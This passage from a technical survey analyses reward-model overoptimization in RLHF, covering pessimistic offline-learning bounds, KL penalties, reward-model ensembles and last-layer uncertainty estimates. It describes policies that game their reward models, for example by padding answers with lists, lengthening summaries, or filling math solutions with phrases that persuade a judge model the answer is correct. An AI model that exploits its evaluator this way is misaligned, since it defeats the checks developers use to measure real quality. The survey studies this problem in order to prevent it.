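The pessimistic policy picks D, the best response, although no labeler compared D with anything. D differs from C by the same feature that separates A from B, and the data give a precise estimate of that feature's value. This inference depends entirely on the linear model. If a comparison gave information only about the responses being compared, as Aouad and colleagues assume, the data would not support picking D.

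With gaps in place of rewards, the proof follows the same three steps as in the bandit case. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the shortfall is at most twice the best policy's penalty, which is

2f · √(u*ᵀΣ⁻¹u*)

where u* is the average feature vector of the best policy minus v. Since f shrinks as √(d/n), the shortfall does too, provided that the data cover the direction u*. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. In their simulations of the example, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's shortfall approached zero and the greedy policy's did not.

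This estimator is less cautious than one that penalizes each response separately, because a single set of weights determines the rewards for all prompts. If an uncertain feature raises the reward on one prompt and lowers it equally on another, the two effects cancel in u and the policy incurs no penalty for that feature.

The choice of reference can matter as much as the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the dataset. In their own example that is B's vector, because B appears in every comparison. With this reference, A has a lower bound of 0.06, while C and D have penalties of 4.0 points. The pessimistic policy then picks A whichever way the single comparison went, and always loses 1.0, which is more than the average loss from trusting the estimate.

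The theorem still holds in this case because D is poorly covered relative to B, which makes the bound uninformative. The data barely show whether A and B are better than C and D, so the answer depends on the reference. Coverage of the best response therefore depends on both the dataset and the reference, whereas with observed rewards it depends only on the dataset.

### Reward functions beyond linear ones

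*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any class of reward functions that contains the true one. Its confidence set includes every function whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within a margin ζ of the best. In the example, the true reward function fits the misleading comparison worse than the estimate does, but this lowers its log-likelihood by only about 1.1. A function that puts A ahead of B by 0.2 instead of 0.1 has a log-likelihood about 12 lower over the 10,000 comparisons. With ζ = 5, the set includes the true function and excludes the other.

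The learner then maximizes a policy's worst-case advantage over the average response of a reference distribution. To measure coverage, Zhan and colleagues take each function in the class and divide its error on the average gap between the target policy and the reference by its root-mean-square error on the gaps that labelers judged. The coefficient C is the largest such ratio. The learned policy's shortfall from the target policy is then at most of order

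C · κ · √(log(size of the class) / N)

where N is the number of comparisons and κ, which is 1/γ, accounts for the small amount of information in lopsided comparisons. If rewards span one point, κ is about 5, and if they span five points, it is about 150. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with κ², so the wider range needs about 870 times as many.

If the target policy is the reference itself, C is zero, and the bound implies that with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the source of one side of the recorded comparisons as the reference.

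Learning from comparisons also requires stronger coverage than learning from observed rewards. In standard offline reinforcement learning, the data must contain the target policy's individual steps. Zhan and colleagues proved that this is insufficient when people judge only whole responses, even if the true reward is a sum over steps, and that no algorithm can solve the problem with more such data.

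For example, suppose that a response has two tokens, each X or Y, and that labelers only compare XX with YY. Each token appears in each position in half of the responses, so the data cover XY token by token. But the labels determine only the total advantage of X over Y across both positions. XY differs from XX only in the second position, so the labels cannot determine which is better.

Coverage of whole responses is much harder to achieve. A policy that makes each token at most 1.1 times as probable as it is in the data can still make a 200-token response 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as probable. For unrestricted reward functions, the bound grows with the square root of this ratio. A reward model that generalizes well can have a much smaller C, but checking this requires knowing the true reward.

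### What the KL penalty changes

These results measure plain reward, but developers train with a KL penalty of strength β. Recent work asks how quickly a learner approaches the best policy under the penalized objective, and the answer is faster. A policy trained on an estimated reward has a penalized shortfall of β times its KL divergence from the best penalized policy. When the estimation errors are small, this is approximately

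variance of the errors / 2β

The unknown constant for each prompt does no harm, because it is the same for every response and so has no variance. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 0.5, the shortfall is about 0.01. Four times as much data halves the errors and cuts the shortfall to a quarter, whereas without the penalty the shortfall would typically only halve.

The approximation fails when a rare response has a large error, because the trained policy amplifies such errors exponentially. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that pessimism handles this case. The method subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward and then applies the usual formula for the best penalized policy. To come within ε of the optimum, it needs a number of observations proportional to 1/ε instead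 of 1/ε², and the data need to cover only the best penalized policy. The paper also proves that some dependence on that coverage is unavoidable and extends the analysis to Bradley–Terry comparisons.

Learners can reach the fast rate without pessimism, but the best such bound for preference data contains a factor of exp(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1 (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*). This is the largest factor by which the best penalized policy can raise any response's probability above the reference policy's.

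The corresponding ratio for the best policy can be far smaller. If half of the reference policy's responses earn the maximum reward, the best penalized policy at most doubles the probability of any response, whatever β is. Pessimism therefore has the largest theoretical advantage when the KL penalty is weak and the reference policy already gives good answers fairly often, and it adds little when the penalty is strong. The exponential factor is an upper bound, so a greedy learner may need less data than it suggests.

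Ji and colleagues worked out nearly exact rates for observed rewards. With S prompts, A possible responses, n observations and a coverage ratio C for the best penalized policy, the shortfall of the pessimistic method is, up to logarithmic factors,

SAC/(βn) when β is larger than √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) when it is smaller

No algorithm can do better in the worst case. With one prompt, 100 responses, C = 2 and 20,000 observations, the switch between formulas happens at β = 0.1. The formulas give a shortfall of 0.01 for β = 1 and 0.1 for any β of 0.1 or less.

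The fast rate comes partly from an easier target. A strong KL penalty keeps the best penalized policy near the reference policy, so approaching it quickly may not yield much reward. Compared with a target policy K nats from the reference, the learned policy's plain reward can fall short by βK in addition to the penalized shortfall. Lowering β reduces βK but raises SAC/(βn). For moderate K, the two terms balance near β = √(SAC/n), where the total is of order √(SAC/n), the ordinary slow rate.

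The guarantee also depends on the form of the penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports the same 1/ε rate for KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one, and the rate again becomes slow when the penalty is weak. For penalties that grow more steeply than KL divergence as a response becomes more probable, Zhao and colleagues proved that neither pessimism nor coverage of the best policy is necessary. Such penalties belong with the methods that change the training objective.

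### What an engineer would have to compute

For a reward model with a fixed body and a trainable last layer, much of the calculation is feasible. With 4,096 features, Σ has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store and invert. The difficulty is the size of the radius f. If reward gaps can reach five points and the dataset has 100,000 comparisons, f is √(4,096/100,000) × 150, or about 30 points, ignoring the unspecified constant and the confidence term. That exceeds any possible gap, so the guarantee is uninformative. Reducing f to 0.1 points would take about nine billion comparisons. An engineer would have to choose a smaller radius by experiment, and the proof would no longer apply.

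Developers also usually train the whole reward model, so the features change during training. Zhu and colleagues extended their convergence result to nonlinear rewards, but the error bound includes a curvature term that stays positive no matter how much data is collected. They left open how to remove this term and how to build a valid confidence set while the features are changing.

The likelihood-based set of Zhan and colleagues avoids the linear assumption, but searching it exactly requires finding, for every candidate policy, the least favorable reward network among all those that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Zhan and colleagues call this "computationally hard in general" and suggest replacing the constraint with a weighted term in the training objective. Gradient descent on that objective may find an unfavorable reward network but not the least favorable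 one. The policy's estimated worst-case value is then too high and may exceed its true advantage, in which case the proof no longer holds.

There are also too many possible responses to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 200-token responses, and the formula for the best penalized policy divides by a sum over all of them. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) call such a sum intractable in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* and use sampling to avoid computing it. Sampling can also estimate the reference policy's average reward, with a small extra error.

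Zhu and colleagues suggest several substitutes, including conservative Q-learning and the KL penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and they see their analysis as a rationale for the KL penalty. Their own example shows that this penalty is an incomplete substitute. If the reference policy gives the four responses equal probability, its average reward is −0.45. After the misleading comparison, training with β = 1 puts 80% of the probability on A and B, and the average reward falls to −0.74. The KL penalty limits the damage, but it treats the well-measured gap between A and B the same way as the barely measured gap between B and C.

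A closer substitute is to train a few reward models on the same comparisons and use the lowest score any of them gives, which takes the minimum over only a few members of the confidence set.

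## Do ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimization?

Ensembles usually reduce overoptimization but don't prevent it. An ensemble consists of several reward models trained for the same task. A developer scores each response with all of them and trusts a high score less when the scores differ widely. This protects against errors that only some of the models make, but not against errors they all make, and experiments have found several of those.

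### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose m reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, r_m. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three rules for turning these into a single reward:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_m) / m

worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r_m

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the developer chooses λ. Taking the mean alone is not a pessimistic rule, because one very high score raises it.

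The table applies the rules to three responses and an ensemble of five.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, −0.5 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 2.0 from all five |
| Mean | 1.48 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Lowest score | −0.50 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Variance | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

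Between A and B, the mean picks A and the worst-case rule picks B. The uncertainty-weighted rule picks A at λ = 0.1 and B at λ = 0.5, switching at about λ = 0.28. Pessimism helps if the fifth model's score for A is accurate, but it rejects the better response if that score is wrong.

All the rules rank C above the other two responses. Even if C is a bad response that every model overrates, no value of λ will lower its score, because the models' scores for it have zero variance.

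The worst-case rule is similar to a variance penalty. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 1.54 below. Adding members therefore makes the worst-case rule more pessimistic but doesn't strengthen the uncertainty-weighted penalty.

The worst-case rule overrates a response only if every member does. Suppose each of five members independently overrates any given response half the time. All five then overrate one response in 32 on average. Among 100 responses, there is a 96% chance that all five overrate at least one, and optimization favors such responses, as it did in the bandit example.

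Both pessimistic rules also depend on each model's zero point, which preference data do not determine. Suppose one model scores two responses 1.0 and 0.0, and a second model scores them 0.0 and 0.5. Each response's lowest score is 0.0, so they tie. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores does not change its predicted preferences, but the lowest scores become 1.0 and 0.0, so the first response ranks higher. Subtracting 10 instead makes the second response rank higher. The mean does not have this problem, because a shift changes both responses' means equally.

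*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) sets the zero point by adding a small term to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. Barla and colleagues build the worst-case rule into a form of DPO. They set each ensemble member's zero point using responses to the same prompt in the data withheld from that member.

### One formula behind the three rules

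*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives all three rules from one formula. The paper treats the reward of a response as a probability distribution p instead of a single number. For an ensemble of m reward models, p gives each model's score a probability of 1/m.

They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favorable distribution Q and pays a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The pessimistic reward is the lowest value that the adversary can reach for

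average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The minimum occurs when Q is proportional to p · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low scores. Writing Z for the average of exp(−r/β) under p, the logarithm of Q/p is −r/β − log Z. The cost term is therefore minus the average of r under Q, minus β log Z. The two averages of r cancel, leaving

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. With β = 1, the adversary puts 75% of the probability for response A on the fifth model's score of −0.5, and the pessimistic reward of A is 0.82. Response B keeps almost all of its 1.20, because its scores leave the adversary little to work with.

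The three rules follow from different values of β. When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change p, and the formula gives the mean. When β approaches zero, changing p costs nothing, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the formula gives the worst case. In between, the formula expands into

mean − variance/(2β) + terms that depend on skewness and higher moments

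These further terms vanish if p is a normal distribution. The uncertainty-weighted rule is therefore exact for normally distributed rewards, with λ = 1/(2β).

Each rule makes a different assumption about the reward model's errors. Using the mean assumes that uncertainty does not matter, and using the worst case assumes that any member's score could be the correct one. The uncertainty-weighted rule assumes that the members' scores are roughly normally distributed. Response A's scores do not fit that assumption, because four are close together and one is far below them.

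| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Response A, exact formula | Response A, mean − λ · variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.34 | −3.51 |

In the last row, the uncertainty-weighted rule gives a reward far below the lowest of the five members' scores, so no weighted average of those scores could produce it.

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF so that developers would not have to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two quantities have different roles and need not be equal. When they are equal, KL-penalized training multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β), up to normalization. With β = 1, training on each of the five members separately would multiply the probability of A by 7.4, 6.0, 9.0, 6.7 and 0.6. Averaging the scores gives the geometric mean of these factors, which is 4.4. The pessimistic formula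 gives their harmonic mean, which is 2.3 and falls below B's factor of 3.3.

The derivation is pessimistic because it assumes an adversary, so it does not show that pessimism is the right attitude. The same paper also starts from a Bayesian view, in which the developer averages over the uncertainty with no adversary, and reaches the formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)]. This version rewards uncertainty and gives A a score of 1.78. The usual reason for assuming an adversary is that optimization against a reward model favors its errors.

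The adversary also cannot introduce a low score that no member gave, so the formula leaves C at 2.0 for every β. The formula depends on an accurate distribution p, which a small ensemble estimates poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they emphasize that their choice of λ works only if the variance matches the reward model's real uncertainty.

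### Five models that differ only in their random seed

Thomas Coste and three colleagues ran the first tests of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models, in the 2023 paper that compared the three rules. They reused the experimental design of Gao and colleagues with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

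Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate.

The experiments used 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization in either setting, but the mean overoptimized with noisy labels.

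These percentages compare results at the end of optimization, when single proxies had already started to overoptimize, so stopping early would also have produced part of the gain. The PPO results give a fairer comparison because the researchers varied the KL penalty, which works much like early stopping. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which substantially lowered its gold reward. The two pessimistic rules needed a penalty of only 0.01 and lost almost no gold reward. At every penalty strength, they matched or beat the average single proxy. Without a KL penalty, both rules still overoptimized under PPO, though less than the single proxies.

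Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five proxies during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% when the policy trained on the uncertainty-weighted reward with λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the policy to responses that the proxies scored similarly. Proxies can agree on a bad response, but in this experiment the responses also scored well under the gold reward.

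Ensembles of four and five reward models performed similarly, with a visible drop at three, and most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles still helped when the proxies or the datasets were larger. But the PPO runs above worked with λ = 0.1, whereas the later formula, λ = 1/(2β), gives λ = 50 for a KL penalty of 0.01. Under that formula, λ = 0.1 describes an adversary with β = 5, who can change the reward distribution far less than the policy can change its own output.

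Coste and colleagues credit the uncertainty-weighted rule to earlier work in deep learning, including MOPO, the offline method that penalizes the largest standard deviation in an ensemble, and an uncertainty-weighted actor-critic method for offline reinforcement learning. The rule did not come from Jin and colleagues' theorem, which they do not cite. For the worst-case rule, they cite optimization textbooks. They argue intuitively that the variance penalty discourages the policy from exploiting a single faulty proxy, but they do not argue that the penalty is at least as large as the error, as Jin and colleagues' proof requires.

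The way they built the ensemble makes that condition hard to meet. All five proxies learned from the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels, so the variance measures how much training depends on chance and doesn't directly measure how much the result would change with different data. If the developer trained only a final linear layer, five fully converged runs would reach nearly the same weights, and the variance would be close to zero even with very little data. The researchers considered giving each proxy a different subset of the data but kept the full dataset because less data makes each proxy worse.

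### Human preferences and separately pretrained models

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested ensembles more severely. For two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, they used human preference data instead of simulated labels. For the third, summarizing news articles accurately, they used a model trained to detect whether a text supports a claim. They also varied both pretraining and fine-tuning. For each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

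On held-out data, the 25 models performed about equally well. The largest models predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries with 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across models. Their scores diverged once the researchers optimized against one of them. Best-of-64 sampling raised the score from the model used for selection by 2.21 points. For the same summaries, scores rose by 1.96 points on models that shared its pretraining run and by 1.68 on models from other pretraining runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the summaries were scored by models from other pretraining runs, which differed only in their random seeds. Less than half of that drop showed up in the scores from models that shared the pretraining run.

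This is why an ensemble of separately pretrained models should work better than one whose members differ only in fine-tuning, and it did. The table shows how often the Reddit summary chosen by best-of-64 sampling beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Rule | Smallest models, separate pretraining | Largest models, shared pretraining | Largest models, separate pretraining |
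|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 73.1% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 71.5% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Lowest score | 72.7% | 86.8% | 88.3% |
| Single model, for comparison | 68.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The choice of rule for combining the reward models' scores matters less than using an ensemble. Pessimistic rules did slightly better than averaging with the smallest models and slightly worse with the largest. Most of the improvement came from averaging, which offline reinforcement learning theory does not count as pessimism. Averaging cancels independent errors, which leaves less for a disagreement penalty to correct.

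Under reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed overoptimization without stopping it. The researchers trained a separate policy at each KL penalty until it had roughly converged. With the smallest reward models on the Reddit task, the larger reward model gave these average scores:

| KL penalty | Single model | Mean, shared pretraining | Mean, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
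| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

The separately pretrained ensemble lost much less than the single model at the weakest penalty, but its best score was only 0.05 points higher. A developer who chose the right penalty for a single small model would have done almost as well. Ensembles helped more with the largest reward models, where the best score was 1.73 for a single model and about 2.4 for either kind of ensemble, so they did more than slow the policy down.

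The larger reward model that judged these results was trained on the same preference data, so it probably shared some of the errors. Results judged by a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more overoptimization.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the trained policies wrote. On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. The share was about the same for policies trained against three of the individual members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them less likely to contain a false statement but also less useful.

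Lists were equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers, so the list habit did not come directly from the labelers' choices. The preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, however, and training exaggerated this preference for length far beyond anything in the data.

The reward models in an ensemble can make the same mistake because they extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples but underestimate it far from the training data. In the earlier length example, five straight-line models would all overrate an 800-token answer by about 6 points but differ from one another by only a fraction of a point, so a penalty based on their disagreement would miss nearly all of the error.

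Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in general terms. Suppose every member's error has a variance of 1 and consists of a part that all members share and a part of its own. The correlation ρ between members is then the variance of the shared part. Averaging J members leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the rest by J, so

variance of the mean's error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/J

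average disagreement among members = (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance in the uncertainty-weighted rule. For five members:

| Correlation between members' errors | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the errors of an ensemble's members become more alike, averaging removes less of the error and the members disagree less. Across ensembles, the disagreement penalty is therefore smallest when averaging removes the least error. Within one ensemble, disagreement can still identify responses on which the members' unshared errors are large.

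Afrin and Shihab also proved that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If all five members score a response at 2.0, its true reward may be 2 with no error or −1 with a shared error of 3. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a human judgment or a checkable answer.

If the ensemble mean's errors have roughly normal tails and variance v, best-of-K sampling overrates its chosen response by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For K = 1,000, this bound is 3.7 points for a single model with v = 1. Averaging five such models lowers it to 1.7 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't lower the bound below 2.6.

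In one test on real models, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, at which even an infinite ensemble would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent models. However, they measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model looks like an error that all members share, so the true figure for the four models may be higher than 1.5.

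*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives the most favorable theorem about ensembles. It proves that KL-penalized training on the mean of n reward models approaches the result of training on the gold reward, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the models are independent draws from a training process whose average prediction is exactly right for every response. If every draw overrates lists by one point, so does the mean, however many models it includes. The paper leaves such systematic biases to future work.

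Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to solve grade-school math problems. Its reward was the probability that a language model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

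The researchers then averaged the judgments of four models from different families, namely the policy itself, a Llama model, a SmolLM model and a Mistral model. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. They averaged the log probabilities, which already gives a single low judgment considerable weight. If three judges give a probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.01, the result corresponds to a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.75 for a plain average. They did not test the worst-case rule. It might have lasted longer, because they report that most judges endorsed the bad solutions, but not that all of them did.

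Outside information worked much better. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. This is simple in math, where correct answers exist and are easy to store. For summaries or advice, the equivalent is a new human judgment.

### Cheaper ensembles and later comparisons

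Five reward models take five times as much computation as one to score each response, and pretraining them separately takes far more. To avoid this, *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and uses the lowest of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this did about as well as three complete reward models and better than one. It also needed one pass through the preference data, while the complete models each got three.

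The scoring layers in this design share almost everything, so the result is surprising if ensembles work through diversity. One explanation is that reward models fine-tuned from the same starting point already differ little, as Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest. Ahmed and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues among their reasons for using the minimum, but that theorem concerns the minimum over every plausible reward function. Three scoring layers may all be among the more optimistic functions in that set.

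More recently, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) used ensembles as a baseline for a single reward model whose several internal components are merged after training. It trained 1.1-billion-parameter policies with PPO against the merged model and against ensembles of four reward models that differed in their random seeds, combined with each of the three rules. Policies trained against the merged model generally reached a higher gold reward than those trained against any of the ensembles. The reward models were weak, though. On one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, the ensembles predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, the merged model at most 58% and an ordinary single model 45%, where guessing would give 50%. Another limitation is that the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies.

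Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining or choosing among five reward models on 120 math problems. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and at least one was correct for 44 of the problems. The best single reward model, chosen in advance, picked a correct solution for nine problems. Selecting by the mean score did so for 12, and selecting by the lowest score or by the uncertainty-weighted rule did so for 13 each. Combining models helped modestly in this test, but a difference of one problem is too small to establish that pessimism beats the mean.

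Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared uncertainty-weighted ensembles with a method that needs only one reward model. During training, this method gives less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model's final layer would reverse whether the response is judged better than average. They tested policies from two families of open models on Reddit summaries and general instructions, and the single-model method had the highest win rate in most settings.

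These later studies provide little evidence on whether ensembles work better or worse at scale. The policies had 1.1 billion parameters in Fu and Xue's experiments and 4 billion in Rentschler and Roberts's, compared with 1.4 billion in the original 2023 tests. The best evidence on size still comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the gap between reward models from different pretraining runs did not close as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

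## Can one reward model estimate its own uncertainty?

A single reward model can provide an uncertainty estimate that rises when its scores become less accurate, using a small fraction of the compute an ensemble needs. Researchers have computed such estimates from the model's last layer, from a normal distribution around its trained weights, and from a second network trained to predict its internal features. Some of the formulas closely resemble the penalty in offline reinforcement learning theory, but nobody has proved that any of them bounds the error of a reward model trained in the usual way.

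### The last layer as a linear model

The final layer of most reward models scores a response with a weighted sum of d features, e(x, y). Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used these features in place of the known features of the linear case. Their penalty U stands below that of Jin and colleagues:

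Γ = β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the dataset

U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all labeled responses

The two formulas have the same form. U also takes little compute, because a developer inverts M once and then needs about d² multiplications per response. For 4,096 features, that is roughly 17 million, far fewer than running the reward model takes.

The resemblance proves less than it seems to, because Jin and colleagues' proof requires fixed features, a reward that is exactly a weighted sum of them, and observed rewards. Ordinary reward-model training changes the features, and labelers provide only comparisons.

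Zhang and colleagues handle the changing features by assuming an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how training changes the network's outputs, is positive definite. In that limit the network behaves almost like a linear model, and they derive an error bound of U plus a constant c. They then drop c, because subtracting the same amount from every score changes no ranking. But c only bounds the remaining error, which can differ between responses, so a policy can still exploit it. Repeating the three-step proof with c included shows that the chosen response falls short of the best one by at most 2U + 2c, where U is the best response's uncertainty. They give no value for c, so this guarantee could be tight or too loose to be useful.

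The matrix M causes a second problem because it counts labeled responses, while preference data measure differences between responses. In the four-response example from Zhu and colleagues, A has both features, B only the first, C neither and D only the second. Labelers compare A with B 10,000 times and B with C once. The first feature appears in 20,001 labeled responses, so it looks well measured under M, but only the comparison of B with C gives information about its weight. That comparison is misleading, and afterward A scores 1.46 and D scores 0.10, while their true rewards are −0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the square root is 0.010 for A and 0.014 for D, so no value of b ranks D above A.

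The Bradley–Terry model implies a different matrix, which Ono and colleagues give in an appendix. It sums uuᵀ over comparisons, where u is the difference between the two responses' features, and weights each term by p(1 − p), the information in that comparison. If we leave out the weights for simplicity, the square root becomes 0.71 for A and 0.01 for D, measured relative to C, and b = 2 is enough to rank D first. This example is deliberately extreme, and the two matrices differ less when labelers compare varied responses.

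In the theory, the size of the penalty also depends on a probability of failure. Zhang and colleagues instead chose b² by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15 and keeping the value that gave the highest proxy reward on held-out prompts while stopping uncertainty from rising late in training.

Their training method, AdvPO, does follow the theory's form for comparisons. It computes a worst-case value for the whole policy, relative to a set of reference responses:

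worst-case value = estimated advantage over the references − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Here g is the policy's average feature vector minus the references' average feature vector. This is Zhu and colleagues' estimator with M in place of their matrix of feature differences, so it is also less cautious than subtracting U separately for each response.

### Does the last-layer signal help?

In a simulated test, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and 30% of the labels flipped. They ran PPO without a KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. U grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward, both on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries.

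They then trained on human preferences and compared pairs of policies. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and people decided the cases where its answers conflicted or tied.

| Comparison | Conversations (200 prompts): wins–losses | Summaries (100 prompts): wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty U on each response vs ordinary PPO | 33.5%–27.0% | 50%–30% |
| AdvPO vs ordinary PPO | 31.0%–20.0% | 75%–18% |
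| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25.0% | 55%–39% |
| AdvPO vs penalty U on each response | 36.0%–24.5% | 67%–30% |

AdvPO's lead on summaries shrank from 57 points to 16 when the PPO baseline also used reference responses, so much of it probably came from the references. With 100 prompts, the 16-point lead could be partly luck. The stopping rules also differed. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on held-out prompts, which is a poor choice once overoptimization begins. For AdvPO, they kept a high-reward checkpoint whose uncertainty was not rising. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using U to decide when to stop, which is simpler than pessimism and needs no gold reward.

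### Bayesian and quantile reward models

A Bayesian reward model replaces the single trained set of weights with a probability distribution over weights that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues tested one version on the last layer by fitting a Gaussian process to the features of 2,000 training responses. A Gaussian process estimates a score and its uncertainty from similarity to known examples. The uncertainty grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward. On summaries, however, it rose sharply between training steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards still agreed.

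Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, went beyond the last layer. They fine-tuned a reward model with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains small added matrices. They then approximated the plausible values of the added weights by a normal distribution, narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. The variance of a response's score is

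variance = ∇rᵀ Σ ∇r

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the added weights and Σ is the covariance of the normal distribution. The square root again has the form of the linear penalty, with gradients as features. Since Σ comes from the Bradley–Terry likelihood, it reflects the information in comparisons, as the last-layer matrix M does not.

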